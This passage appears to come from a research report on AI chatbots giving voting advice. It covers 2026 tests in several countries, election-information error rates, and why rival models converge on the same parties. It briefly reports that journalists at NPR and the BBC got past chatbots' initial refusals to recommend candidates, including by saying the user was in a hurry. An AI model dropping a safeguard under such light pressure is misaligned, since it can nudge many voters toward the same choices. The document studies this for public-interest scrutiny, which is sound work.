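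Shortly before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, the BBC tested six chatbots with only three fictional voters (Summer, *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*). BBC Wales had designed six such voters with the National Centre for Social Research to represent different parts of the electorate. Journalists posed as three of them and asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok whom to vote for. Some of the chatbots refused at first, but with further prompting, all six recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters.

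Two of the voters, Siân and David, had clear political beliefs. For each of them, the chatbots generally made similar recommendations, in line with those beliefs. The third, Lauren, was a floating voter who didn't follow politics closely. The chatbots had no information about her except that she drove a truck, was single, rented a flat, and worried about the cost of living and the National Health Service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and Grok suggested Reform UK, a right-wing populist party.

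This is what one would expect if the chatbots were matching voters to parties with reasonable competence. Siân and David gave them something to match. Lauren's worries are common among supporters of every party, so no answer followed from them, and each chatbot had to fill the gap with something else, perhaps a guess about how truck drivers vote. (The BBC gives one recommendation per chatbot, so some of the disagreement about Lauren may be randomness that a second try would have changed.)

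But if the difference is stable and many undecided voters describe themselves as vaguely as Lauren did, those who asked ChatGPT would all hear about Labour and Plaid Cymru, and those who asked Grok would all hear about Reform. The two effects would cancel out only if both products had equally many users. ChatGPT has over four times as many users as Grok in the United States, and if British use is similar, its suggestions would reach far more of these voters.

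The chatbots also made factual errors, mostly different ones. Claude wrongly described Plaid Cymru's leader as a former leader. Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency, Meta AI misrepresented the Liberal Democrats' plans for income tax, and Gemini listed a politician who had died in 2025 as a likely candidate. Comparing two chatbots' answers would have exposed most of these mistakes. It would have helped less with the lists of candidates, because many of the chatbots left out some or all of the candidates for one or more parties.

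### Comparing the tests

The four tests measured different kinds of sameness:

| Country | Assistants | Invented voters | Standard of comparison | What the test mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4 chatbots | 200 per party | Two voting advice applications | Concentration |
| Hungary | 2 chatbots | 5, each repeated 10 times per question | The party whose positions the profile copied | Repeat consistency and missing parties |
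| Denmark | Models from 6 families | Built from candidates' answers | An even spread across parties | Concentration |
| Wales | 6 chatbots | 3 | The beliefs assigned to each voter | Cross-assistant agreement |

There is fairly strong evidence that chatbots concentrate their recommendations on a few parties. In both the Netherlands and Denmark, they recommended a few parties far too often and some hardly ever. The German survey study found the same when it used real people's views, with Gemini over-recommending the AfD and almost never naming two parties of the left, Die Linke and the BSW. The evidence that different chatbots give the same voter the same answer is much weaker. Only the BBC set out to compare a wide range of chatbots voter by voter, and it used only three voters. Headlines about "the chatbots" tend to obscure this gap in the evidence, because a pooled figure such as the Dutch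 56 percent could come from four chatbots that agree most of the time or from four that favor the same two parties but often disagree about which voters to recommend them to.

Current evidence suggests that chatbots mostly point voters with clear views in the same general direction, such as recommending a left-wing party to someone with a left-wing profile. They also leave out some of the same parties. They differ in how strongly they favor the leading parties, how they handle slogans, what factual mistakes they make and what advice they give people who have said little about their politics.

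No simple rule predicts which party will benefit. The Dutch favorites were the two parties that forecasters expected to win the most seats, which suggests that chatbots favor big parties. But in Hungary ChatGPT ignored the eventual winner, and in Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese experiment the small Communist Party benefited. Being new doesn't predict the result either, since JA21 did well in the Dutch recommendations and Tisza did badly in the Hungarian ones. Ideology is no more reliable, because the chatbots over-recommended the far right in the Netherlands and Germany but parties across the spectrum in Denmark. Results from one country are a poor guide to another, so finding out which party chatbots will favor in an election requires testing them on that election.

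The voting advice applications that chatbots are compared with also deserve some skepticism, because not all of them are open about their methods. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contrasts chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, whose methods it considers transparent and verifiable. But Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026) had to file a freedom of information request to see the inner workings of a popular Danish application, even though a major news outlet had used it for general, municipal and European elections.

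The results may also depend on what text the chatbot is given. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three recent models short passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked the models to report those positions. They scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and appropriate confidence. In the German test, the models averaged 97 percent when the passage was clear, 86 percent when the researchers removed the relevant evidence, and 80 percent when they added a conflicting passage. The failures varied with the party's name, which suggests that the models relied on prior ideas about the parties. The results suggest that an assistant given each party's program might do better than the Danish models, which had nothing to consult. However, the study did not test voting advice, and reporting one party's position is much easier than choosing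 among 15 parties.

### What invented voters leave out

Invented profiles let researchers give every chatbot exactly the same information, as often as they like, and know the right answer in advance. The profiles are unlike most real voters, though, because hardly anyone agrees with a party on every statement in a questionnaire. A real voter might share the Socialists' views on rent and pensions and the PVV's on immigration, and care about one of these issues far more than the others. A profile that copies a party's positions ought to be the easiest kind to match, so in that respect the Dutch and Hungarian failures are more serious. But error rates for such profiles can't be applied to real voters, for whom two or three parties may fit about equally well.

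Real conversations also unfold differently from tests. Liberties sent a full list of opinions in one message, while a real user may mention two issues, get a cautious reply and either give up or keep asking. The BBC's journalists kept asking and got recommendations that a less persistent voter would not have seen.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, used real people's accounts instead. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states in the last days before the November midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from pro-Democratic to pro-Republican, without being shown whether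 memory had been on.

Among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, the raters found only two outright recommendations. Tests that push a chatbot until it names a party therefore measure a kind of answer that many users never get, at least from ChatGPT in an American race. The slant that did appear was mostly in emphasis. With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or less than about a tenth of a point on the scale.

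A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could make its advice less uniform, because a Democrat and a Republican who type the same question get slightly different answers. Liberties used clean sessions, which exclude this effect. The effect was small in the American study, so the clean-session results are probably roughly right for ChatGPT. It might be larger in a country with many parties, where a remembered remark about farming or religion could change which party comes first.

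The biggest gap in the tests is that they include few undecided voters. Nearly all the Dutch, Hungarian and Danish profiles had a full set of opinions and a party that matched them. Such people need advice less than someone like Lauren, who hadn't decided and had little to tell the chatbot. Hers is also the only case here in which leading assistants clearly disagreed about a voter. To find out whether they usually disagree about undecided voters, researchers would need to give every major chatbot several hundred profiles as sketchy as hers, each more than once.

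## Ballot measures, candidates and policy questions

Many American voters reach the bottom of a long ballot unsure how to vote. They may be certain about the Senate race but have no idea who should be a community college trustee or whether to renew a property tax. In November 2026, Californians had 14 state propositions to research, according to Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), as well as the candidates and any city or county measures.

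In a race between parties, most voters already know how they will vote before they ask an assistant. Someone who usually votes for Democrats can do so without looking anything up, and an assistant given this information will probably recommend the Democrat, leaving the vote unchanged. The AI Voting Advice Project found that the twelve models it tested were also most likely to advise the voters who needed advice least. The models refused 6 percent of the time when an invented voter was liberal on both social and economic issues, and 11 percent when the voter was conservative on both. They refused 84 to 88 percent of the time when the voter agreed with a party on the issues but disliked its methods.

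Like ballot measures, nonpartisan offices have no party labels, and a label is little help in a primary where several candidates belong to the same party. Local contests also get little news coverage, so a chatbot may find only a handful of relevant web pages, such as the official voter guide, a few endorsements and perhaps one local news article. A voter who starts without an opinion has little reason to doubt the chatbot's answer and few other places to check it. Shared advice could therefore have the most effect in these contests. But it may displace less independent judgment than expected, because many people already follow a newspaper's endorsements or a party's slate card for this part of the ballot, or leave it blank.

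### Two trials on California ballots

Much of the evidence on how chatbots handle a whole ballot comes from individuals who tried it themselves. David Brancaccio, a Marketplace correspondent, tried three chatbots on his California ballot in October 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander had used Claude for the state's June primary, and he published his prompt and two of the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*. These single-user trials can show what the advice looks like, but not how often other voters would get the same advice.

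Alexander described himself to Claude as a centrist liberal who wants more housing built, is wary of government overreach, and likes the writers Kelsey Piper, Matt Yglesias and Ezra Klein. For each contest he asked for the candidates' backgrounds, policies and endorsements, the main differences between them, and advice.

One of the contests was Measure A, a nine-year extension of a $48 annual tax on each parcel of property in the Peralta Community College District, which covers Oakland, Berkeley and some neighboring cities. Voters first approved the tax in 2012. The extension would raise about $8 million a year for teaching and student services, and it needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Claude set out the case for voting yes and then described the district's troubled history. A state review in 2019 found a high risk of insolvency, the accreditor put all four colleges on probation in 2020,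 and the district had four chancellors between 2019 and 2023. Claude also pointed out that a flooring company with district contracts had given $75,000, about half of the money the yes campaign had raised. It leaned weakly toward yes but added that voting no on accountability grounds would be defensible.

Claude presented this as a verdict for someone with Alexander's outlook. But of the five reasons it gave, only one depends on anything he had said about himself, namely that community colleges suit a liberal who wants to help people get ahead. The other four were that the tax was not new, that the worst mismanagement was several years old, that nobody had organized against the measure, and that $48 is a small sum. Claude could give those four reasons to almost any voter in Oakland. If it does, much of the advice on a measure like this will be the same for everyone, even when users describe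 their politics first. (A voter who opposes all taxes would presumably hear something else.)

Claude also wrongly suggested that abstaining would make the measure harder to pass. The two-thirds requirement applies only to votes cast on the measure, so an abstention doesn't change how many yes votes it needs. Each no vote raises that number by two.

Alexander graded Claude on ten contests in which he was initially unsure. It recommended the candidate he eventually voted for in five of them and his second choice from a large field in three. In the other two, he disagreed with the recommendation but could see the case for it. He voted after reading the advice, so Claude may have persuaded him in some of the five matches, and the results may overstate how well it matched him with candidates.

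Alexander attributed some of the misses to Claude reading too much into a few words. It treated him as a single-issue voter on housing, and it leaned away from Republicans, probably because he had called himself liberal. For state superintendent of public instruction, it recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had coauthored a law funding phonics-based reading lessons, because it took phonics to be Piper's most urgent cause. Alexander voted for Josh Newman. Short self-descriptions like his are a likely source of uniform advice, since many Californians who disagree about schools, policing and rent would describe themselves only as liberal.

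Finally, Alexander asked Claude to ignore his beliefs and name the candidates it would recommend if it knew nothing about him. Claude changed four of its recommendations, and he preferred three of the new ones. Most of its picks stayed the same, which fits the reasoning on Measure A, but the test is weak because Claude had just spent a long conversation tailoring its advice to him.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten posted another assistant's answers on the same two contests, apparently guesses about how the reader would vote. The assistant chose a different candidate for superintendent, Anthony Rendon, but it also leaned toward yes on Measure A, at 65 to 70 percent, and mentioned the donation from a contractor. It may have been working from Claude's text, so the overlap proves little. Another reader had asked Claude to consider electability in the same primary. Claude rated one candidate as more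 electable than a rival who was ahead in the polls, then withdrew the claim when the reader asked why. Which candidate is more electable doesn't depend on who is asking, so if Claude makes that mistake consistently, it will mislead all its users in the same direction.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published the most important number for these contests, which is how often several assistants give the same voter the same yes-or-no advice on the same measure. Barmettler's test on Swiss referendums comes closest, but it gave the chatbots no information about the voter. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment on three California measures in 2024, but it compared a single purpose-built chatbot with the state's voter guide.

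The LLM Election Observatory, built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could be adapted to study voting advice. It puts the same questions to several chatbots every few days and varies details such as the user's location and party (Abazorius, *Q&A*, 2026). The questions cover topics such as election certification, contested issues and predicted results. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) reports that the researchers thought it too early for definite conclusions about bias or accuracy.

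A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give each of five assistants the same 200 voter profiles and ask twice for a yes or no on all 14 California propositions. This would produce 28,000 answers, a little over twice as many as Atkinson and Saproza collected from Gemini. The researchers would have to correct for chance agreement, which is high when there are only two possible answers, and repeat the test without profiles to see how much voters' views change the answers. On Alexander's ballot, the voter's views seem to have changed fewer than half of the answers.

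### Recommendations in candidate races

Researchers and journalists have tested candidate races more often. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports NPR's test of five chatbots on New York races from governor to state assembly, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the results. NPR invented a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter, and all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates to any of them. The reporters got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but Gemini still refused. None of the five gave a list to the independent, whose main concern was the cost of living.

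The independent voter got the least advice, despite having the most use for it. But in Wales, ChatGPT and Grok did suggest parties to Lauren, who had similar worries. How chatbots treat undecided voters may therefore depend on the country, the product's current settings or how hard the tester pushes.

NPR's persistence probably explains most of the difference between its results and those of the Algorithms+Elections Project. The project's participants sent a question, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if one cares most about the cost of living, and didn't argue with the reply. They got only two outright recommendations, both with ChatGPT's memory switched on. In one of them, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. The raters gave that answer the most pro-Democratic score possible, but scored the answer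 the same person got with memory off as neutral.

Chatbots can be just as cautious when first asked about a local race. When a writer for CommonWealth Beacon asked ChatGPT about the mayoral and council elections in Somerville, Massachusetts, it initially declined to choose but offered to describe the candidates and their positions.

OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that in a sample from late September 2026, about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude (one in 10,000) included a request for whom or what to vote for. The share of users who ask at some point must be considerably higher, because a regular user may have dozens of conversations in a week and the sample ended more than a month before the election.

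### What models answer when asked about policy

Voting on a ballot measure is a lot like responding to a statement in a voting advice application, since in both cases people say whether they agree with a proposal. If a voter asks how to vote on a measure and says nothing else, the model's own inclination becomes the advice. Studies of models' opinions are therefore more relevant to ballot measures than to the choice of a party.

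Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from Germany's 2025 federal election to GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek and Grok 3 mini. They asked for each answer 100 times in German and 100 times in English, then counted how many of a model's answers were identical to each party's. Two of the models scored as follows in German:

| Party | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek |
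|---|---|---|
| Greens | 84% | 63% |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 76% | 71% |
| Die Linke (Left) | 66% | 61% |
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | 45% | 50% |
| FDP (Free Democrats) | 45% | 29% |
| AfD | 26% | 26% |

Grok had the same lean, although the leaders of its maker, xAI, had said they wanted it to be less "woke". In English, its answers matched those of the Greens on 66 percent of statements, the SPD on 63 percent and the AfD on 11 percent. In both languages, all three models' answers matched the AfD's least often.

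The order of the parties is more informative than the percentages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek agreed more with every party in German than in English, so the language of the question, or the models' greater use of "neutral", affected the scores considerably. DeepSeek's best match in English was only 42 percent, not far above the one-third match that random answers would produce.

These models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already out of date when Germany voted. A larger study by Yang and colleagues, which Kurtulus and Kruspe summarize, also tested old models. It put American survey questions to 43 models and found that 76 percent of them gave answers favoring the Democratic candidates in the 2024 presidential race.

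Newer tests suggest that the shared lean persisted into 2026, at least on questionnaires. The models' own answers in the Danish study were centrist or left of center, and the answers in Barmettler's Smartvote test mostly agreed with each other. The evidence on actual referendums is less clear, because Grok 4.20 answered no to progressive and conservative Swiss proposals alike. An assistant that tends to answer no favors whatever law is already in force, which could help either side. The effect would be especially strong on a measure like the Peralta tax, where each no vote counts for two.

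A political lean in a model's own answers doesn't necessarily affect its advice to voters who state their views. The three models in the Wahl-O-Mat test agreed least with the AfD, yet Gemini, which was not among them, recommended that party too often to German voters. On a ballot measure, the model's lean probably matters most when the voter says little or when the voter's stated views don't settle the question. Both situations are common with local taxes and technical propositions.

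### How often the facts are wrong

Audits of chatbots' election answers report error rates from zero to over a third, largely because they ask different questions and count different things as errors. States United found factual errors in 7 to 8 percent of answers from ChatGPT and Google in the fall of 2025, and none in early 2026, when it asked routine questions about three states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on voting procedure in ten states in June 2026. In English, 12 percent of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent left out something a voter might need. The researchers chose some of the states because they had recent rule changes or lawsuits, which made the test harder.

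Bot Mutiny also covers an October study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The study found that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9 percent of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

The most alarming figures come from the company Forum AI. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error and that 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The second figure covers much more than factual errors, because an answer failed if it leaned partisan or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts.

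Chatbots have particular trouble listing candidates. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running, the list was incomplete in 89 percent of answers about governor, 36 percent about attorney general and 29 percent about secretary of state. Every answer about the Arizona governor's race was incomplete. At the time, at least nine people had declared and filing was still open.

In the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots had often relied on inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. When several chatbots rely on the same inaccurate page, they can all repeat its mistake.

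### Whether chatbots make the same mistakes

Some chatbots are wrong much more often than others. In the study for Innovating for the Public Good, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, the share of complete and accurate English answers ranged from 61 percent for Meta's Muse Spark to 89 percent for GPT-5.5.

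Both studies reached at least some of the models through programming interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public products have. Anthropic raised this objection to Claude's results. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had checked both versions of Claude and found them comparable.

Even so, most of the answers to a few questions were wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues had 12 answers to each of 150 questions, one in English and one in Spanish from each of the six models. About 15 percent of all answers were outdated or inaccurate, but on four questions, seven to nine of the 12 were. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of even one question having seven or more would have been only about one in ten. A model that gets something wrong in English may well get it wrong in Spanish too, but that can't account for the clustering. Even if every model always erred in both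 languages or in neither, there would be only about one such question on average.

Most of the mistakes the models shared were outdated rules. All six models told Pennsylvanians, in at least one language, that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six gave Arizonans the old deadline for fixing a signature problem, five business days after the election instead of five calendar days. A voter who checked one chatbot against another could easily have got the same wrong answer twice. A second opinion would have been more useful in Ohio and North Carolina, where the best model gave complete and accurate answers more than 80 percent of the time and the worst 30 percent or less.

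Chatbots were making shared errors of this kind as early as January 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects tested five leading models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none correctly said that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls. Four also wrongly said that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before an election, according to PBS, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019.

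Voting procedure should be one of the easier subjects for a chatbot, because election offices publish the rules and journalists cover changes to them. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to civic matters that are less visible and less written about. Many local ballot measures fit that description, and none of these audits checked whether chatbots accurately describe a measure's cost or likely effects.

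## Why rival chatbots converge

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI compete for users and keep most details of their training secret, yet their chatbots can give the same voter the same advice. Their models may have learned from similar text. The companies may also use similar methods of tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When a user asks about an election, rival chatbots may retrieve the same few web pages. Any model may also favor the option people have written about most, even if others are just as good.

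The most detailed evidence comes from Japan, where chatbots from several companies steered left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party (JCP), which holds about 1 percent of seats in the lower house.

### The Japanese experiment

In the week before Japan's snap election of February 8, 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked chatbots which of 11 parties an invented voter should choose. They count five models from three companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched the social network X.

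Each prompt included the voter's sex, region and type of area (urban or rural). In one of the 25 policy conditions, the voter stated no opinion. In the other 24, the voter took a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues and called that issue the most important. The combinations made 1,100 profiles, and repeating them daily produced 36,300 answers.

Voters' stated opinions affected the recommendations far more than demographics did. On the issues with the largest effects, an opinion moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while the voter's sex moved it by 7 at most. Region and type of area mostly made no measurable difference.

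Left-leaning opinions sent all five models toward the JCP, but not on every issue. The table gives the change in the JCP's share, in percentage points, compared with a voter who stated no opinion:

| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Be wary of an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
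| Replace nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | +67 |
| Cooperate with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 | +1 |
| End the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |

The voters' opinions don't explain why the models chose the JCP. The Social Democratic Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi were as far left on the constitution and nuclear power. The JCP was also a poor match on China. When a newspaper asked about closer relations, the Social Democrats were in favor and the JCP took neither side, yet GPT-5 Mini and Gemini often recommended the JCP.

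Voters with right-leaning opinions sometimes got less uniform advice. When the voter wanted to keep the consumption tax, GPT-5 Mini recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) about 68 percent of the time, while the web-only Grok did so about 22 percent of the time. But the LDP had proposed a limited cut, and only Team Mirai, a small party, wanted to leave the tax as it was.

A voter who states one opinion often matches several parties equally well, so the experiment mostly measured how chatbots choose among them. A fuller description of the voter might have separated the JCP from its rivals, but many real users say just as little about themselves.

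The pattern also appeared in larger models. In March, Miyazaki and Hall tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 100 profiles each. With web search on, left-leaning opinions raised the JCP's share by 39 to 60 points. All four companies have released newer models since.

### Open and blocked websites

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to which sources chatbots can read. Major Japanese newspapers tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit their sites. Two of these newspapers, Asahi and Nikkei, are suing the AI search company Perplexity, according to Hall (2026) in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. The JCP's website is open to crawlers and includes *Akahata*, a party newspaper with a masthead, news stories and signed editorials. On this account, chatbots looking for election news find the party's paper and treat it as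 journalism.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The JCP's site was among the most cited sources. When Miyazaki and Hall asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models classed the big newspapers and broadcasters as news almost every time, but they often classed the party's paper, *Akahata*, as news too. That may not be an error, since *Akahata* does publish news. A model's label for a site also doesn't show how much the site affects the model's recommendations.

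*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), states more firmly than the chatbots' citations justify that access to sources drives the results. Both versions of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, especially Nikkei, but had some of the strongest leanings toward the JCP. GPT-5 Mini relied more on party websites but leaned less toward the JCP on several issues. Gemini almost never gave links, so nobody outside Google can tell which sources it used.

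Switching off web search is a more direct test, because the convergence should disappear if live search caused it. When Miyazaki and Hall did this in March, left-leaning opinions still raised the JCP's share in every model that gave usable answers. The increase was 56 points with search and 60 without for GPT-5.4, 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each of these models got only 48 left-leaning profiles, so the small differences between searching and not searching could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every request when it couldn't search.

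Among the smaller models, the effect was as strong or slightly stronger without search in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but it weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Live search therefore seems to add to the convergence in some models, but it can't be the main cause in most of them, which had already learned in training to associate left-wing opinions with the JCP.

Open websites could still matter at that earlier stage. A site that lets in search crawlers probably also lets in the crawlers that gather training text, so the party's articles may have entered the training data while some newspapers' articles did not. But decades of books, encyclopedias and news reports about the JCP's defense of the constitution could have had the same effect on the advice, and the runs without search can't show which explanation is right. Opening news sites to AI crawlers might therefore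 change the advice less than the paper implies.

### Similar text and similar tuning

Companies can end up with politically similar training text even if they use different documents. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the data behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the collections did not overlap. Each collection had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, were also similar across the collections. Across those issues, the positions in the text and the positions the models expressed had a correlation of 0.88.

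A correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that the text caused the opinions, and these models are much smaller than commercial ones. The findings also cover only English text and general political opinions. They might explain why models trained by different companies lean the same way on a questionnaire, but not why chatbots named the JCP to Japanese voters rather than the Social Democrats. When voters stated no opinion, the five chatbots didn't all lean left, and three of them named the LDP in 41 to 50 percent of answers.

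Most of the models that Ceron and colleagues studied already had their political leanings before tuning. In OLMo 3, the only one with public tuning data, the leanings persisted afterward. Tuning is therefore unlikely to be the source of these opinions, although it may strengthen them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one in OLMo 3's tuning data, though few of the documents were political.

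Tuning could make rivals alike in another way, because developers often train one model on text written by another, and the trained model can keep detectable traces of the one that wrote the text. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this practice among the possible reasons why models fail together. If two companies use text from the same model, their assistants may behave similarly even though the companies never cooperated. Tuning also teaches a model when to refuse, and refusals affect voting advice as much as opinions do.

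### The pull of the familiar answer

Models converge even on questions that have no right answer and no political content. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Some of the others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a weaver. Time is one of the least varied topics they tested, so the figure overstates how much models usually converge.

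Much the same could happen with parties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of what people write about defending Japan's constitution mentions the Communists, 35 percent the Social Democrats and 25 percent Reiwa. A model that reproduced these proportions would recommend the Communists 40 percent of the time, but one that always gave the most likely answer would recommend them every time. Rival models that also gave the most likely answer would do the same if their training text mentioned the Communists most often, even by a small margin.

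General fame doesn't explain the choice well. The JCP, founded in 1922, may be better known than Reiwa, founded in 2019, but the Social Democrats descend from the party that was Japan's main opposition for decades. The European audits also found that chatbots sometimes neglected large parties. Chatbots may instead favor a party that writers connect closely with the issue a voter mentions. This is a guess, because nobody has counted such connections in the training text of a commercial model.

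### Telling the causes apart

The four causes predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training text | Train models on different text and tune them identically | The models recommend different parties |
| Similar tuning | Compare each model before and after tuning | Rival models agree more after tuning |
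| The same web sources | Remove the JCP's pages from the search results | The JCP loses recommendations |
| Familiar options | Give the parties invented names and supply their platforms | Recommendations spread across the tied parties |

Outside researchers could run the last two experiments cheaply. Removing pages would be more informative than switching off search, because the model would still get current news from other sources. Changing the names would show whether a chatbot responds to a party's platform or to what it has learned about the party. There is some reason to expect an effect, since Peters and colleagues found that models' mistakes about German and Dutch parties depended on the party's name. Only the companies can run the first two experiments on their own products, because they don't publish the training text or the untuned versions.

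The convergence may have more than one cause. Training text could create a weak association with the JCP, tuning could turn it into a firm recommendation, and a search could then find party articles that seem to confirm it. Removing any one of these causes might reduce the convergence without ending it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured the errors that AI models share on thousands of questions unrelated to voting. These studies test whether models from different companies behave like independent advisers, but they can't show which party chatbots will favor.

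In the largest of these studies, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. In a separate comparison of 71 models, two from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often. More accurate models may therefore be more alike, although part of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys that mark two correct models as wrong.

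Hard questions are another innocent explanation for shared errors, since all models tend to fail on them. Kuai and colleagues allowed for this when they tested 18 models from six families on biology and psychology questions. For each pair, they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard a question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. They still found more shared failures than chance would produce, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their method can't identify the cause.

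Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. Nine opinions were worth about as much as two independent ones. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six.

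Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the overlap in their errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 if they came from different companies and 0.44 if they came from the same one, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, because the answers were judged only against a majority view.

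A lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared mistakes, because the models' accuracy matters as well. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models are each wrong 30 percent of the time. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 16.6 to 14.5 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 20 percent lowers that chance to 9.8 percent.

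Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a similar pattern in 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read the judgments from the models' internal activity as well as their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of cases in which both models accepted a false claim was similar, at 8.9 percent for pairs from different families and 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another method, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

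Models are still far from identical. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading models disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of multiple-choice questions. For voting advice, these studies are most relevant to factual claims, such as what a bond would cost or how a candidate voted. They are less informative about how models choose between two parties that suit a voter equally well, because neither answer is an error.

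### Algorithmic monoculture

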